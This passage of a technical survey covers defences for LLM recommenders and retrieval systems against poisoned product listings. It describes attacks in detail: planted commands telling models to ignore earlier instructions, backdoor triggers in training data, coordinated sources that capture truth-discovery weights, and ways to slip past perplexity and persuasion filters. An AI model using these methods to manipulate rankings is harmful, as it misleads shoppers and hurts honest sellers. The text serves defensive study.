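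More recent models react strongly to source names, but often not as a designer would want. Khan and colleagues found that models treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent age in years, and that some preferred news sources with fewer followers. Telling models not to favour any news source did little. In Song and colleagues' tests, stating that the website had no bearing on price also changed almost nothing, but stating that the disfavoured retailer was usually cheap cut the favoured site's share by 7.4 to 22.5 points. A shop should probably calculate one label itself and tell the model exactly how to use it, since the model would otherwise have to interpret raw facts such as account age.

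Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, change the model's attention instead. A language model contains many attention heads, which control how much each word draws on earlier words. Their method has three steps:

1. Rescale the credibility scores s of the retrieved documents to (s − min) / (max − min), so the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
2. On about 100 sample questions, suppress a false document in one head at a time and measure how far the probability of the false answer drops. Keep the heads with the largest drops.
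3. When answering a real question, multiply those heads' attention to each document by its rescaled score, then adjust the totals to sum to 1.

Llama 3 8B answered 64.3% of general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA correctly when given four sound documents, and 36.8% after the researchers added one false document. CrAM raised accuracy to 64.4% with perfect credibility scores and 62.2% with GPT-3.5's scores, compared with 57.7% for deleting low-scoring documents and 49.5% for putting credibility labels in the prompt. On the two other models tested, CrAM with GPT-3.5 scores beat deletion by only 1.8 and 2.6 points on TriviaQA, so a shop that can remove suspect text may gain little from changing the model's attention instead.

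CrAM also requires access to the model's internals, which a shop renting a commercial model usually lacks. Its rescaling can heavily penalize honest sellers. If ten trustworthy listings have credibility scores ranging from 0.85 to 0.95, the listing at 0.85 is rescaled to 0 and receives no attention in the selected heads.

### Estimating credibility and truth together

Many sources have no useful record, especially on the open web. Truth discovery estimates their reliability from the claims themselves. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, set out the general procedure, which in its simplest voting form runs as follows:

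1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, accept the answer with the most total weight behind it.
3. Reset each source's weight according to how often its claims match the accepted answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For numerical claims such as decibels, step 2 can use a weighted average. In one common version, which Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, step 3 becomes:

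weight of source u = log(total squared error of all sources / squared error of source u)

Truth discovery can return an answer that most sources contradict. In an example from Li and colleagues, two of three sources give Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya, but the method returns Hawaii because the third source is more accurate about other politicians.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts the procedure to language models in a system called RA-RAG. The model answers each question separately from each source's documents, or returns "I don't know". A second model discards answers that the documents do not support, and the system groups answers with the same meaning. It then estimates each source's weight on a set of checking questions, using the loop above. For a new request, it goes through the sources from most to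 least reliable until four have given relevant answers, then takes a weighted vote.

With 1,000 sources, stopping at four cut the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to 8.66 and the cost from 9.6 cents to less than a tenth of a cent. Accuracy fell only from 0.780 to 0.768.

Hwang and colleagues also tested nine sources while increasing how many were hostile. Each hostile source gave false information 90% of the time. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions people typed into Google.

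| Hostile sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Unweighted vote | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.740 | 0.737 |
| 4 | 0.458 | 0.634 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.409 | 0.557 | 0.672 |
| 7 | 0.294 | 0.327 | 0.558 |

RA-RAG did well even with seven hostile sources, but each of them independently picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so their votes split while the honest sources agreed. A seller running seven accounts would have them all give the same wrong answer.

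### How a coordinated group captures the weights

Suppose five sources report the noise levels of ten kettles, and one seller controls three of the sources. The seller's sources report correct figures for nine kettles but list the tenth at 38 decibels, when its true figure is 54. The two honest sources report correct figures for all ten.

In the first round every source has a weight of 1, so 38 decibels wins by 3 to 2. The procedure then checks each source against the accepted answers. The seller's three sources match on all ten and get a weight of 1.0, while the two honest ones match on nine and get 0.9. In the second round, 38 decibels wins by a wider margin, 3.0 to 1.8. The results have now settled, with the honest sources rated less credible than the seller's.

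The seller can get a false figure accepted while controlling a minority of the sources. Suppose the seller controls two of five sources. The three honest sources make occasional mistakes, so they match the accepted answers 80% of the time. The seller's two copy the accepted answers on other products, so they match every time. If each source's vote is weighted by its match rate and only two honest sources have reviewed the tenth kettle, the false figure wins by 2.0 to 1.6. New products are vulnerable to this attack because few people have reviewed them.

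Fang and colleagues showed that a small group of malicious raters can do damage. They tested their attack on a dataset in which 38 people rated the sentiment of 700 texts from −100 to 100. When 10% of the raters were malicious, the attack raised the average error to 93.69. The attack formula uses squared error, and if the reported figure does too, the typical shift was about 10 points.

The weakness comes from treating agreement between sources as independent evidence. The probabilistic versions that Li and colleagues describe multiply the probabilities of the sources' claims, as if each source had reached its answer alone. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) lists methods that model dependence between sources, which should help when one source copies another. Fang and colleagues tested two other defences against their own attacks, and both substantially reduced the resulting error. One splits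 the sources into groups, computes a weighted average in each and takes the median of those averages. The other removes sources with suspiciously large influence on the result.

A shop can also test some kettles itself and hold those results fixed from the start of the loop. Li and colleagues note that some methods accept known facts as constraints. But a seller who lies only about the tenth kettle loses no credibility unless the shop tests that one.

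### What SafeGEO found

A single source can also do a lot of harm in tests of shopping agents. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied generative engine optimization (GEO), rewriting web content so that AI systems feature it more prominently. They wrote 600 shopping requests, 100 for each of six product types, including baby monitors and office chairs. ChatGPT's shopping research tool supplied candidate products and web pages. GPT-5.5 recorded which requirements each product met, and human reviewers audited 60 cases.

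For each request, the researchers picked three products that were not the right choice and promoted them one at a time by rewriting a single seller-controlled page. The products themselves and all the other pages stayed the same. The rewrites drew on seven techniques:

- claiming that the product meets a requirement it fails
- leaving out an important limitation
- adding praise that has little to do with the request
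- presenting the seller's text as independent, which Wen and colleagues call authority laundering
- adding citations or expert-sounding language that does not support the claim
- using headings and repeated search terms to make the product stand out
- giving the model commands

These produced 22 attack variants. Seven used one technique each, seven combined techniques for diagnosis, and eight imitated pages such as buyer guides and comparison notes. As a control, the researchers wrote a truthful page in the same format.

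The largest effect was on Devstral Small 2, where the flawed product went from reaching the top three 12.7% of the time to 95.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most resistant of the four models, but its rate still rose from 4.6% to 72.6% on average across the realistic variants. On the other three models, the page posing as an independent buyer guide got the flawed product into the top three in 78% to 93% of cases. Even when Gemma 4's response identified the flaw, the product reached the top three 58.6% of the time.

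Wen and colleagues then tested five simple defences, each a change to the agent's instructions. The table shows how often the flawed product reached the top three, averaged over the realistic variants.

| Defence | What the agent had to do | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rank as usual | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Defensive prompt | Require clear support for important claims and keep uncertainty where sources disagree | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
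| Rationale elicitation | Give a reason and cite lines for each top choice | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Evidence breakdown | List supporting and conflicting evidence for each product before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |
| Context balancing | Compare claims across all pages so that none dominates | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Instruction filtering | Treat commands in the pages as non-evidence | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |

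Evidence breakdown worked best on all three models. Its largest reduction was 39.2 points, on Qwen. With it, the share of cases with a correct product in the top three rose from 60.8% to 69.7% on Qwen but fell from 47.9% to 43.4% on Devstral. Asking a model to explain its choice afterward was unreliable, since it can cite the seller's own misleading lines. Instruction filtering did almost nothing because most of the attacks contained no commands.

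None of the five defences used a record of who wrote each page. Evidence breakdown can show that a seller's page and a pricing page disagree, and a credibility weight could then help decide which to believe. Wen and colleagues did not test the two methods together, so the size of any extra benefit is unknown.

### Credibility that a seller can write or buy

A seller can also write signs of credibility into a listing. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how large a price increase such phrases could offset. They showed models two closely matched products, added one sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. On GPT-4o, "Recommended by audio experts" offset a 19.8% higher price for headphones. A claim of more than 10,000 customers offset 12.9%, while "A popular choice" offset only 0.7%.

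The same endorsement was worth 1.6% on Claude Sonnet, mainly because that model is very sensitive to price. At equal prices, all six models in the comparison chose the endorsed product at least 75% of the time. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) likewise found that the weight agents give to ratings and reviews varies widely between models, so a shop has to measure these effects on the model it uses.

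The endorser's field also mattered. The audio experts' endorsement was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, but one from a suitable field was worth 21.6%. These results come from six product pairs in each of two categories, so the exact percentages may not hold for other products.

Names can also be forged. Khan and colleagues found that models link a source's brand name to its web addresses and social media handles when these resemble the name, and warn that impersonators could exploit this. The shop should therefore take credibility from its own records and keep it in a field that sellers cannot edit. It should also remove unverified endorsements from item text before ranking.

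Weighting accounts by their records doesn't stop a seller from opening more of them. If the shop adds up the weights, a dozen new accounts at 0.1 each outweigh one established reviewer at 0.9. Limiting the total weight of linked or very similar accounts would help. Hou and colleagues' ANTIDOTE describes a method called Sieve, which merges claims about the same product attribute so that repetition counts for less, without judging who is malicious.

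An attacker can get around such a limit by buying a trusted account. At α = 0.5, an account with credibility 0.9 would raise the week-old kettle's score from 0.57 to 0.85. At α = 1, the score would rise from 0.36 to 0.81, so the more a shop relies on credibility, the more a trusted account is worth to an attacker. Stolen accounts cause the same problem. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that RA-RAG updates its weights only periodically, so a hacked source could spread false information under its old weight until the next update. A shop can shorten that delay by lowering an account's weight as soon as its owner, payment details or type of goods changes, but this would also lower the weight of honest sellers who move house or start a new product line.

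## Filtering retrieved items for anomalies

An anomaly filter examines the text of a listing and flags or demotes text that is unlike normal item text. Because it examines the text itself, a seller can't change its result by buying a trusted account with a good record. To build a filter, a shop has to choose a signal that separates poisoned text from honest text, set a threshold on held-out examples, and decide what happens to flagged listings. It also needs to record the reason for each flag, since many flags will fall on honest sellers.

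### Perplexity and fluent text

Perplexity is the simplest signal. A language model reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 30, the text's perplexity would be 30. Garbled strings, such as those a program finds by trying token after token against a model, can have perplexities in the thousands.

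A perplexity check on a whole listing can miss a short inserted string. Suppose a 300-token kettle description has a perplexity of 30, and the seller replaces ten of its tokens with a string whose own perplexity is 50,000. The perplexity of the whole text rises only to about 38. Yu and colleagues therefore split each text into ten-token windows and flag the text if any window's perplexity exceeds 20,000. They use GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, so the check takes very little compute.

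Perplexity filters fail against fluent attacks. In the GuardAgent study, Yang and colleagues set a perplexity threshold that flagged about 1% of honest texts. It caught 2% of the attacks on Amazon listings for musical instruments and 1% of those on Yelp businesses, about as many as flagging 1% of listings at random would have caught.

Many attackers now use a language model to write their text, which makes it fluent. *DrunkAgent* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to polish the text for its attack on recommender memory, and the polished text had lower perplexity than the text from six older attacks. Legitimate product titles are often far from fluent. For example, "Full Size Beginner Electric Guitar Bundle Kit" is a string of nouns and adjectives. A perplexity threshold high enough to let such titles through will probably let most attacks through too.

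The filter is still somewhat useful against garbled strings, provided the shop sets the threshold using its own listings. Yu and colleagues tested their filter on 1,776 texts from StealthRank, an attack that optimises for fluency as well as rank. Their threshold of 20,000, chosen using other data, caught 22%. A threshold of about 8,757, fitted to the StealthRank collection, would have caught between 23% and 63%, depending on which model the attack had used, while flagging 1% of honest texts. Their filter reads only the first 1,024 tokens, so a seller could place a string after that point. They recommend scoring long texts in overlapping segments.

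They compared perplexity with several other signals on their two main attacks, the step-by-step arguments and the invented reviews.

| Signal | Arguments caught | Reviews caught | Honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.8% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| LLM safety classifier | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Phrase list written for the study | 79.2% | 70.5% | 14.2% |
| Phrase list published with the attacks | 88.9% | 34.4% | 19.6% |
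| Length above 3,437 characters | 87.2% | 80.2% | 1.1% |
| Persuasion score with two extra checks | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.2% |

The safety classifier can miss a glowing review of an engine hose because the review contains no harmful content. Phrase lists flag many honest sellers because words such as "best" and "first" are common in ordinary listings. A length check works well only because these attacks had a median of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest texts. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest texts, the check did no better than chance.

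### Scoring how a listing argues

Yu and colleagues observed that the most successful attacks give the ranking model an argument for choosing the product. So their defense, SCI-Defense (last row of the table), uses an LLM judge to look for five persuasion techniques that earlier research on advertising, propaganda and deception identified.

| Device | Ordinary use, which scores low | Forceful use, which scores high |
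|---|---|---|
| Authority | One safety certificate | A pile of certificates and expert endorsements |
| Social proof | A star rating and a review count | A claim that everyone is switching to this kettle |
| Scarcity and urgency | A delivery time | "Only three left, buy now" |
| Comparative claims | A neutral comparison of specifications | An attack on a named rival |
| Narrative purposiveness | A description of features | A story or series of steps that ends in a verdict to buy |

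For the kettle request, the system would work as follows:

1. The judge, GPT-4o mini, reads one listing in full, together with the names of the other nine products, and scores each device from 0 to 1.
2. The system combines the five scores into a persuasion score S and flags the listing if S is at least 0.55.
3. The perplexity filter checks the same listing for garbled strings.
4. A relevance check looks for an unusual density of search terms, specifications and uses, for unusual closeness to the request, and for superlatives that contradict the product's star rating.
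5. The ranking model orders all ten listings as usual. The system then moves any flagged listing to the bottom and leaves the others in their existing order.
6. It records which check raised the flag and, for persuasion, the five scores.

The persuasion score is the larger of two numbers:

S = max(0.25 × authority + 0.20 × social proof + 0.15 × scarcity + 0.20 × comparison + 0.20 × narrative, b)

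Here b = 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65), where m is the highest of the five scores, and b = 0 if m is below 0.65. With b, one forceful device can trigger a flag even when the other four are absent. The engine hose text scored 0.8 for comparative claims, 0.9 for narrative and 0 for the rest. Its weighted sum is 0.34, but b is 0.65, so the system flagged the hose and moved it from first place back to tenth.

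In practice, b determines the result in almost every case. The judge scores in tenths, and b is 0.53 when the strongest device scores 0.7 and 0.59 when it scores 0.8. A threshold of 0.55 therefore amounts to flagging any listing with at least one device at 0.8 or above. In the tests, 92.9% of attacks and 0.89% of honest texts reached that level. A text that used three devices at 0.6 each would score at most 0.39 and pass.

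The judge does not assess whether a claim is true. Honest listings contain many specifications and suggested uses, and Yu and colleagues expected that a judge assessing these without seeing the request and the catalogue would flag honest sellers.

### Setting the threshold on held-out data

A filter will look better than it is if its threshold is chosen on the same examples used to test it. Yu and colleagues set aside a fifth of their queries, with 288 attacks and 1,437 honest texts, and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while flagging no more than 1% of the honest texts. They then tested the filter on 1,152 other attacks and 5,754 other honest texts. It caught 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the invented reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the honest texts, slightly above the 1% limit. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted a product into the top three.

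Because the judge scores in tenths, a small change to the threshold can have no effect or a very large one. Recall is the same at thresholds from 0.54 to 0.59. At 0.60 it drops to 46% for arguments and 42% for reviews, because only texts with a device at 0.9 or above still count. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 raises recall to 95.8% and 97.7%, but roughly doubles the false positive rate, to 2.5%. A shop should plot recall and false positive rate against the threshold for its own judge before choosing a setting.

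The threshold is also specific to one judge and one wording of the rubric. When Yu and colleagues paraphrased the rubric and scored 180 texts five times, only 71.7% of the texts got the same decision every time. Changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to the larger GPT-4o mattered less, and the two models agreed on 98.9% of 720 texts. Both models come from OpenAI, though, and current models from other companies could behave differently. GPT-4o mini also wrote the attacks, which may have made them easier for the judge to recognise.

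Two filters are comparable only at the same false positive rate. For example, *GEO-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for ranking manipulation, sets its LLM judge to a 6% false positive rate, the rate at which a simple promotional-keyword filter flags original descriptions.

The filter caught only 50% of the arguments and 77% of the reviews for informational web passages, compared with 97.5% and 100% for Amazon products. An argument for a web page about tax law sounds less like a sales pitch and rarely contains criticism of a rival. The web sample was small, with 96 test queries, and the target page was already in the top three for 63.5% of them, so only 30 of the web attacks promoted their target. Even so, a recommender that retrieves blogs and forums as well as listings should have a separate threshold for them.

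Removing one device, authority, from the rubric would have cut the false positive rate from 1.2% to 0.5% with no loss of recall on the main attacks. Yu and colleagues kept it to catch invented certificates and endorsements, but did not test whether the filter needs it for that. The extra false positives probably fall largely on honest sellers of heavily certified goods, such as baby monitors.

### Attacks that win without arguing

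Yu and colleagues also tested texts that promote a product in other ways. They appended a short passage to 120 listings for each type of text in one test, and rewrote 480 descriptions in another. They left every threshold unchanged.

| What the text contains | How it entered the listing | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Invented certificates and endorsements | Appended | 100% |
| Invented popularity | Appended | 100% |
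| Invented expert quotations | Rewritten | 69.8% |
| Inflated specifications | Appended | 30.8% |
| Gentle persuasion meant to avoid detection | Appended | 25.8% |
| A block of repeated search terms | Appended | 25.0% |
| Invented citations | Rewritten | 12.7% |
| Made-up statistics | Rewritten | 2.7% |
| A confident tone | Rewritten | 2.1% |
| A list of every possible user and setting | Appended | 0.8% |

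The week-old kettle's false noise level is an example of this gap. "38 decibels at full boil" is a plain specification, so nothing in it would raise the judge's score. A list of every possible use passes the judge for the same reason, yet it improved the product's rank in 17.5% of queries. The relevance check was meant to catch such texts, but at its cautious threshold the only extra texts it caught were those that repeated search terms.

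Most of these texts were weak attacks. The manipulative rewrites put the product in the top three in 7 to 8% of queries, compared with 7.1% for the unedited descriptions. But each rewrite was a single attempt, while the attacker could revise the arguments and invented reviews. The results do not show how well a list of uses or a set of false specifications would work if a seller revised it in the same way.

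Short arguments are also hard to catch. When Yu and colleagues cut the main attacks to the length of an honest description, the share that reached the top three fell from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%. SCI-Defense lowered that only to between 15% and 19%. The looser threshold of 0.45 cut the success rate of the version that kept the most attack text from 17.5% to 5.4%. Limiting the length of descriptions may therefore be worthwhile, even though a length detector is easy to evade, because sellers with less room to argue are less persuasive.

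Yu and colleagues conclude that a complete defence needs a second reader to check claims against the request and the catalogue. They did not build one, because they had found the gap using their test data and wanted any fix to be designed and calibrated on new data.

### Learning rules from mistakes

SCI-Defense uses a fixed rubric, so someone has to rewrite it when sellers change their methods. GuardAgent writes its own rules and revises them when it makes mistakes. (An earlier safety system for AI agents has the same name but is unrelated.)

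The training loop resembles reflection in AgentCF, with a detector in place of a shopper:

1. A language model drafts a few starting rules about signs such as odd spelling, exaggerated claims and false urgency.
2. The detector sees two versions of a title, one honest and one poisoned, picks the one it thinks is poisoned and explains why.
3. The system compares the answer with the correct label and stores the case if the detector was wrong.
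4. After three mistakes, GPT-5 reviews them together. It looks for signs in the honest titles that misled the detector and signs in the poisoned titles that it overlooked.
5. GPT-5 then revises the rules, changing existing ones where possible and adding new ones only when it has to.

When a new title arrives, GPT-5 reads it with the current rules and the three most similar labelled examples, then answers yes or no with an explanation. Recall fell from 0.88 to 0.67 on Amazon and from 0.68 to 0.49 on Yelp when the method did not review several mistakes at once, probably because rules drawn from one mistake fit that case too closely.

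Yang and colleagues trained and tested the system on six kinds of attack, from typos and stray punctuation to a full rewrite of the title. They used only attacks that had raised an item's rank.

| Detector | Amazon recall | Amazon false positive rate | Yelp recall | Yelp false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Language model with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
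| Fixed starting rules | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Similar labelled examples, no rules | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| GuardAgent | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

Labelled examples account for much of the gain over a model given only instructions. On Yelp, adding the learned rules to the examples raised recall by just three points but cut false positives from 4% to 1%.

GuardAgent is weakest when the attacker replaces words with synonyms or similar words. One attack changed "Full Size Beginner" to "Full Waist Beginning" in a guitar title. That example is clumsy, but many substitutions produce a title an honest seller could have written. The problem is worse on Yelp because business names follow no standard pattern, so an odd word is weak evidence of an attack.

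Yang and colleagues also trained GuardAgent on the six attacks and tested it on DrunkAgent, which was not in the training data. It detected every case with almost no false positives. This is encouraging, but DrunkAgent's text is easy to recognise for a detector that analyses meaning, because it contains rows of exclamation marks, a command to ignore earlier instructions and an outright claim that the product deserves the top rank. The test does not show whether GuardAgent would detect an unfamiliar attack written as a calm product description.

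The method needs labelled pairs, and a shop that has never confirmed an attack has none of its own. It could make some by running published attacks on its own listings, as Yang and colleagues did, but the rules would then reflect attacks that researchers already know. Confirmed cases from the shop's reviewers would be better training material. Shops that keep old versions of listings could also show the detector the text before and after an edit, so that it works with pairs in daily use as well as in training, though the study did not test this.

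### Training a scanner on invented attacks

A shop can also have a language model invent the attacks. Ning, Fan and Li (2025) did this in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* for a threat that starts in training. An insider or contractor adds fake purchases to the training data so that the recommender learns to favour any item whose title contains a secret marker, called a trigger. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack worked nearly every time.

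The P-Scanner defence uses one model to generate triggers and insert them into clean titles, while a second model learns to detect them. The first model then learns to produce more of the triggers that the second missed, and training continues to alternate between the two. The trained scanner checks item titles in advance and removes flagged items from the candidate list, so it adds little delay to a request.

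Ning and colleagues compared P-Scanner with a model that rewrites every title. The table gives results for short triggers at the end of titles. Accuracy, measured on lists with no poisoned items, is the share of cases in which the first recommendation was the item the user chose.

| Data | Attack success: no defence | P-Scanner | Rewriting | Accuracy: no defence | P-Scanner | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
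| LastFM (music) | 99.2% | 0% | 4.5% | 50.4% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| MovieLens (films) | 95.7% | 0% | 2.3% | 47.4% | 42.1% | 27.1% |
| Steam (games) | 99.5% | 0% | 5.4% | 43.9% | 41.8% | 33.4% |

P-Scanner stopped the attack completely in these tests, but accuracy on clean lists fell, by more than nine points on LastFM, which suggests that it also removed some legitimate items. A general-purpose model without the extra training flagged far more legitimate titles. Yang and colleagues' untrained detector, however, missed most attacks, so a shop cannot assume that an off-the-shelf model will flag too many items rather than too few.

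Yang and colleagues note that P-Scanner targets explicit, unnatural triggers and leaves fluent promotional rewrites largely unexplored. *ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (2024) deals with such rewrites, in which a language model makes an item's text resemble that of popular items. Its detector, RewriteDetection, splits the text in two and has a language model predict the second part. Wang and colleagues say this is meant to detect whether a language model has maliciously altered the text. The method presumably flags text that is too predictable, unlike perplexity filters, which flag surprising text. Many honest sellers now write their listings with the same language models, so a shop would have to check how many honest listings such a detector flags.

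### Removing, demoting or rewriting

Once the filter has flagged a listing, the shop can remove it before ranking or demote it afterwards. Yu and colleagues note that both would block the same attacks. Shoppers who scroll down can still find a demoted product, which matters if the flag was wrong. But the ranking model still reads the demoted listing's text, and any criticism of rivals in it could change the order of the other nine kettles. An agentic recommender could also copy the text into memory. It is probably safest to withhold the flagged text from the model but still show the product lower on the page.

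The shop also needs to check who wrote the flagged text. SCI-Defense assumes that sellers control only their own listings, so demoting a listing affects the seller who wrote it. But a rival could plant crude advertising about a competitor's kettle in a review or blog post so that the filter demotes the kettle, much as a planted command hurt the earbud brand in Paeng's test. If a third party wrote the text, the filter should discard the passage without changing the item's rank.

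A third option is to rewrite every listing before ranking, without trying to find the poisoned ones. Yu and colleagues tested this on 240 attacks, of which 105 had succeeded. They also tested cutting every description to 500 characters.

| | Neutral paraphrase | Cut to 500 characters | SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks blocked | 98 of 105 | 104 of 105 | 104 of 105 |
| Honest texts altered or demoted | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
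| Honest items pushed out of the top three | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Extra model calls per ranking | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three block the attacks, but the first two displace about seven times as many honest items as the third and don't show the shop which seller to investigate. Cutting descriptions at a length limit needs no extra computation. It worked very well here, probably because the attack text came after the original description, but a seller who knew the limit would put the attack text first.

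Paraphrasing works better than SCI-Defense against attacks that contain no argument. Of the 51 manipulative rewrites that reached the top three, paraphrasing blocked 35 and SCI-Defense blocked only 10. But paraphrasing also undid legitimate improvements. Yu and colleagues improved descriptions in legitimate ways, such as simplifying the language, and 44 of these improved descriptions reached the top three. Paraphrasing pushed 30 of them back out, while SCI-Defense pushed out none. A shop that paraphrases every description therefore removes much of the ranking benefit of writing a clear one.

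In the DrunkAgent study, by contrast, Yang, Hu and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model paraphrase the text and found that the attack still worked. It became stronger on office products, perhaps because the new wording made the planted text more meaningful.

The two studies attacked different systems with different text. The attacks in the SCI-Defense test were long arguments, tuned round by round to one ranking model, and they had to succeed in a single ranking. A neutral paraphrase can remove much of what made them persuasive, such as the first-person story and the verdict. DrunkAgent pairs a short promotional claim with commands that stop later memory updates from replacing it.

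The commands account for most of DrunkAgent's effect. On music albums, the full attack put the target first for 40.4% of users, compared with 7.1% without the commands and 5.1% for the unedited description. If the paraphrase had removed the commands, the attack should have fallen to about 7.1%. It kept working, so the commands probably survived in some form, perhaps because the model paraphrased them faithfully or obeyed them. A shop that paraphrases listings should find and delete commands before paraphrasing, and should tell the paraphrasing model to keep only facts about the product. Neither study ran the other's attack, so this explanation is untested.

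Ning and colleagues also found that rewriting broke their triggers, which depend on exact characters, but reduced accuracy on clean lists by between a quarter and two-fifths. Their recommender's input is mostly titles, and a paraphrased film title may no longer identify the film.

### How often a flag is wrong

A false positive rate of 1.2% sounds small, but a recommender checks ten listings for every request. If errors fall independently, the chance that at least one honest listing in a list of ten gets a wrong flag is:

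1 − (1 − 0.012)¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

About one request in nine would therefore involve a wrong flag. That share rises to 22% at the looser threshold's rate of 2.5%, and to 26% at GuardAgent's 3% on Amazon. Many of these flags do little harm because the listing would have ranked low anyway, which is why SCI-Defense displaced only 0.6% of honest items from the top three. But the seller loses a great deal if the flagged listing is a kettle that would have ranked second.

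The share of flags that are right depends on how common poisoned listings are. If p is the share of listings that are poisoned:

share of flags that are right = recall × p / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a million listings, using 93% recall (the average over the two main attacks) and a 1.2% false positive rate.

| Poisoned listings | Poisoned listings flagged | Honest listings flagged | Flags that are right |
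|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93,000 | 10,800 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 11,880 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 930 | 11,988 | 7% |

No one has a firm figure for how many listings sellers have poisoned, and published tests can make a filter's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. Yang and colleagues report that 97% of GuardAgent's flags on Amazon were right, but half of their test texts were poisoned. If one listing in 1,000 were poisoned, only about 3% of the flags would be right at the same recall and false positive rate.

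Raising recall hardly helps, because if one listing in 1,000 were poisoned, even a filter that caught every poisoned listing would be right in only 8% of its flags. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1.2% to about 0.09%. The study's 1,437 held-out honest texts would be too few to set a threshold for that rate reliably, since only one or two of them would cross it.

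A shop could make the filter's flags more accurate by running it only on listings that rose sharply in the rankings soon after an edit. If one in 20 of those were poisoned, 80% of the flags would be right with no change to the filter. This would also cost less, because the judge would no longer have to read ten listings for every request. It would miss listings that were poisoned when first published, so the shop should also check new listings that rank unusually high.

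Automatic demotion is hard to justify when nine flags in ten may be wrong. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences, and reviewers need to know what to look for. SCI-Defense makes this fairly easy because a single device usually triggers the flag. For example, if the record shows that a listing scored 0.8 for comparative claims, the reviewer can go straight to the sentence about a rival's kettle. The record should also include the exact text, the threshold, and the versions of the judge and rubric, since rewording the rubric can reverse a borderline decision. With those details, the shop can rerun the check when a seller appeals, and the seller can see which sentence to change.

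## Cross-checking claims across retrieved items

An anomaly filter misses a false noise figure because it reads like any other specification. A recommender can catch some such falsehoods by comparing claims about the same thing in different texts. Most methods for doing this come from question answering, where a language model produces one answer from several retrieved passages. They limit how much a few planted passages can change that answer.

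### Answering from each passage alone

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe RobustRAG, which keeps the passages apart until the model has answered from each one:

1. The model answers the question from one passage at a time, and says "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. Ordinary code extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer adds nothing.
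3. The code drops every keyword whose count is below a threshold.
4. The model answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

For short answers, with n the number of answers other than "I don't know", the threshold is:

threshold = min(0.2 × n, 3)

For multiple-choice questions, the method reduces to a vote, and the condition for its guarantee is simple. Suppose the system reads k passages and an attacker can plant k′ of them. The planted passages push out k′ honest ones, so k − k′ honest answers remain. The attacker cannot change the result if, among those honest answers:

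votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

This works because the planted passages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up and cannot take any from the winner. Suppose the question is whether a kettle is noisy, and its seller wrote two of the ten passages. If the answers from the other eight split six to two, the lead is four, and two planted votes cannot overturn it. If they split five to three, two planted votes produce a tie.

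The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the defence, the model and the request. With one planted passage in ten, Mistral-7B's answers were provably correct for 71% of multiple-choice questions. For short free-text answers, the figure was 26% to 38% on the two open models tested. Free text is harder to guarantee because the attacker can decide whether keywords with middling counts are kept. A question is considered safe only if every combination of those keywords still leads to the right answer. With five of the ten passages planted, the guarantee covered no questions.

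RobustRAG made requests 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. It barely changed accuracy on most ordinary questions, but Mistral-7B's score for writing short biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100, because a list of keywords loses much of a long answer. Accuracy also falls on questions whose answers combine facts from different passages. *InceptionRAG* (2026) tested a similar defence, with separate answers and a majority vote, and found that it lowered attack success but markedly reduced accuracy on such questions. A shop's recommender would have the same problem if a kettle's capacity appeared only in the listing and its noise level only in a review.

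In the original tests, real attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports that a later attack using a single planted document succeeded 43%, 39% and 20% of the time on three sets of questions against a defence built on the same design. One possible reason is that when only five passages yield an answer, the threshold is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so a keyword from a single planted passage survives.

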